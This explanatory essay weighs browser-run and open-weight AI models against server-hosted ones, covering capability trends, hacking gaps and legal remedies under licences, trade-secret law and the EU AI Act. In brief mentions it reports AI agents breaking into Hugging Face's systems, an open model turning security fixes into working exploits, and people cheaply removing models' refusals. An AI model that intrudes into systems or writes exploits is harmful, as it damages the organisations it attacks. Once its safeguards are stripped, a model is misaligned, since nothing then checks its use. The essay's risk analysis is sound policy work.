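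Local models also reach people whom servers don't serve well. *Expanding built-in AI to more devices with Chrome* (Sweeny, Beaufort and Sullivan, 2025) described running Gemini Nano on ordinary processors as a way to bring speed, privacy and lower costs to many more users. A local copy is harder to take away, too. A company can withdraw a server model that a hospital relies on, or change it halfway through a scientist's experiment, but a scientist who has the model file can repeat the experiment years later.

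Some people make a similar argument about much larger models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

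#### The case that it will soon matter more

The argument from weakness may not hold for long. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the price of reaching a given test score falls by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). The price of answering a question from a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The decline for a given level of performance slows over time, from 66% a quarter at first to 32% two years later.

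These are prices for models that run on servers. A company can cut its price by using better chips or accepting less profit, and neither makes a model small enough to run in a browser. The figures show that abilities rarely stay expensive, but we can't use them to predict when a particular ability will run on a laptop.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. This was still the newest estimate for home hardware listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in late 2026. But a typical visitor's computer doesn't have a card like that. Several of the models behind the estimate also have about 32 billion weights, which take up 16 GB at 4 bits each and would take 43 minutes to download at 50 megabits a second.

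Some much smaller models in the same data also did well. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, released in August 2025, has 4.2 billion weights and would take up about 2.1 GB at 4 bits per weight, less than Chrome's own model. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, the science test in the price example, compared with 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of October 2024. But on MMLU-Pro, Hunyuan-4B scored 52% and Claude 77%. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimize small models for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the scores suggest.

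Tunguz (2026), in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*, cites *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), which found that the best local model did at least as well as a leading server model on 23.2% of everyday questions in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025. But a model can handle most everyday questions without being able to do anything dangerous.

Other recent estimates cover open models of any size. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the best of them four months behind the best closed models on average, and in October it put them 6 to 7 months behind in hacking ability. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a gap of 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from an earlier 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3, a leading open model, turned Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each. But leading open models are far too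 large to run in a web page.

#### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different models in mind. A disease predictor with a few million weights won't become a hacking tool as the field advances, because a saved file doesn't improve by itself. People can retrain it or connect it to other software, but they would usually do better to start with a newer model. Fast progress matters for the models a developer ships later. Models small enough to run in a browser were fairly weak in 2023 but much more capable by 2025, so fitting in a browser isn't a safety standard that a developer can apply year after year.

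Some harms also don't depend on leading abilities, so the size of the gap doesn't matter for them. Image generators small enough for a home computer can already make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, and a weak model can still give bad medical advice. A developer should ask what the model could do without its safeguards, and whether similar models are already public. If it could do serious harm and no similar model is public, a server is the only one of the three arrangements that leaves the developer with a remedy.

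### What the law can do about a copy

#### Licences

A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 lets anyone change a model and share the result. Removing the model's refusals doesn't breach the licence, so the developer can't enforce it against someone who does this.

Other licences restrict how a model can be used. CreativeML Open RAIL-M, the licence of the early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, bans a list of harmful uses. People who share a modified version have to pass on the same bans. Users also have to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, though a licence can't recall old copies.

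To enforce a model's license terms, the developer has to find the person who broke them. A contract normally binds only those who accepted it, and someone who gets the file from a stranger may never have accepted it. The developer could then rely on copyright, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers weights, because a training program, rather than a human author, sets their values.

A takedown notice to a hosting company is often quicker than a lawsuit, but it removes only the copies that company hosts. In March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta had GitHub remove a tool for fetching them, but the weights kept circulating.

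#### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law protects models best when they stay on servers. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive covers information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. Weights on a well-guarded server can meet all three conditions. If someone steals them, the holder can also take legal action against a later recipient who knew, or should have known, that they were stolen.

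A developer who sends an unencrypted ONNX file to every visitor will struggle to argue that it is secret. The directive also allows people to study and take apart a product that is publicly available or that they lawfully possess, unless they are under a valid duty not to. US federal law likewise doesn't treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. Encrypting the file and making visitors accept terms would strengthen the developer's case, even though encryption doesn't stop a skilled visitor from copying the model. If the weights then become public, they may no longer qualify as a secret.

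#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which include most language models but not a skin classifier. Providers have to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts open models from the first two duties if the weights are public and the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely. Under the European Commission's guidelines, licences that allow only research or non-commercial use do not qualify. A developer who adds restrictions to keep some control may therefore lose the exemption.

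The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a browser-sized model with 1.5 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²³ floating-point operations. That is just above the 10²³ that the European Commission uses as a guide to what counts as a general-purpose model, and about one-sixtieth of the level for systemic risk.

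The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For AI systems, the EU AI Act defines withdrawal as aiming to stop further supply, and recall as aiming to get a system back or disable it. A provider can do both when the model runs on its own server. If the model runs in a web page, the provider can stop supplying the file, but the order gives it no new way to reach the copies on other people's computers.

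The Act does little about people who alter those copies. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the model above, that is about 5.4 × 10²² floating-point operations. Retraining it on ten million tokens would take 9 × 10¹⁶, or 600,000 times fewer, and removing its refusals can take even fewer. Someone who strips the safeguards from a browser-sized model and posts the result would therefore usually have none of a provider's duties. Other laws, such as those against fraud, still apply to what people do with the model.
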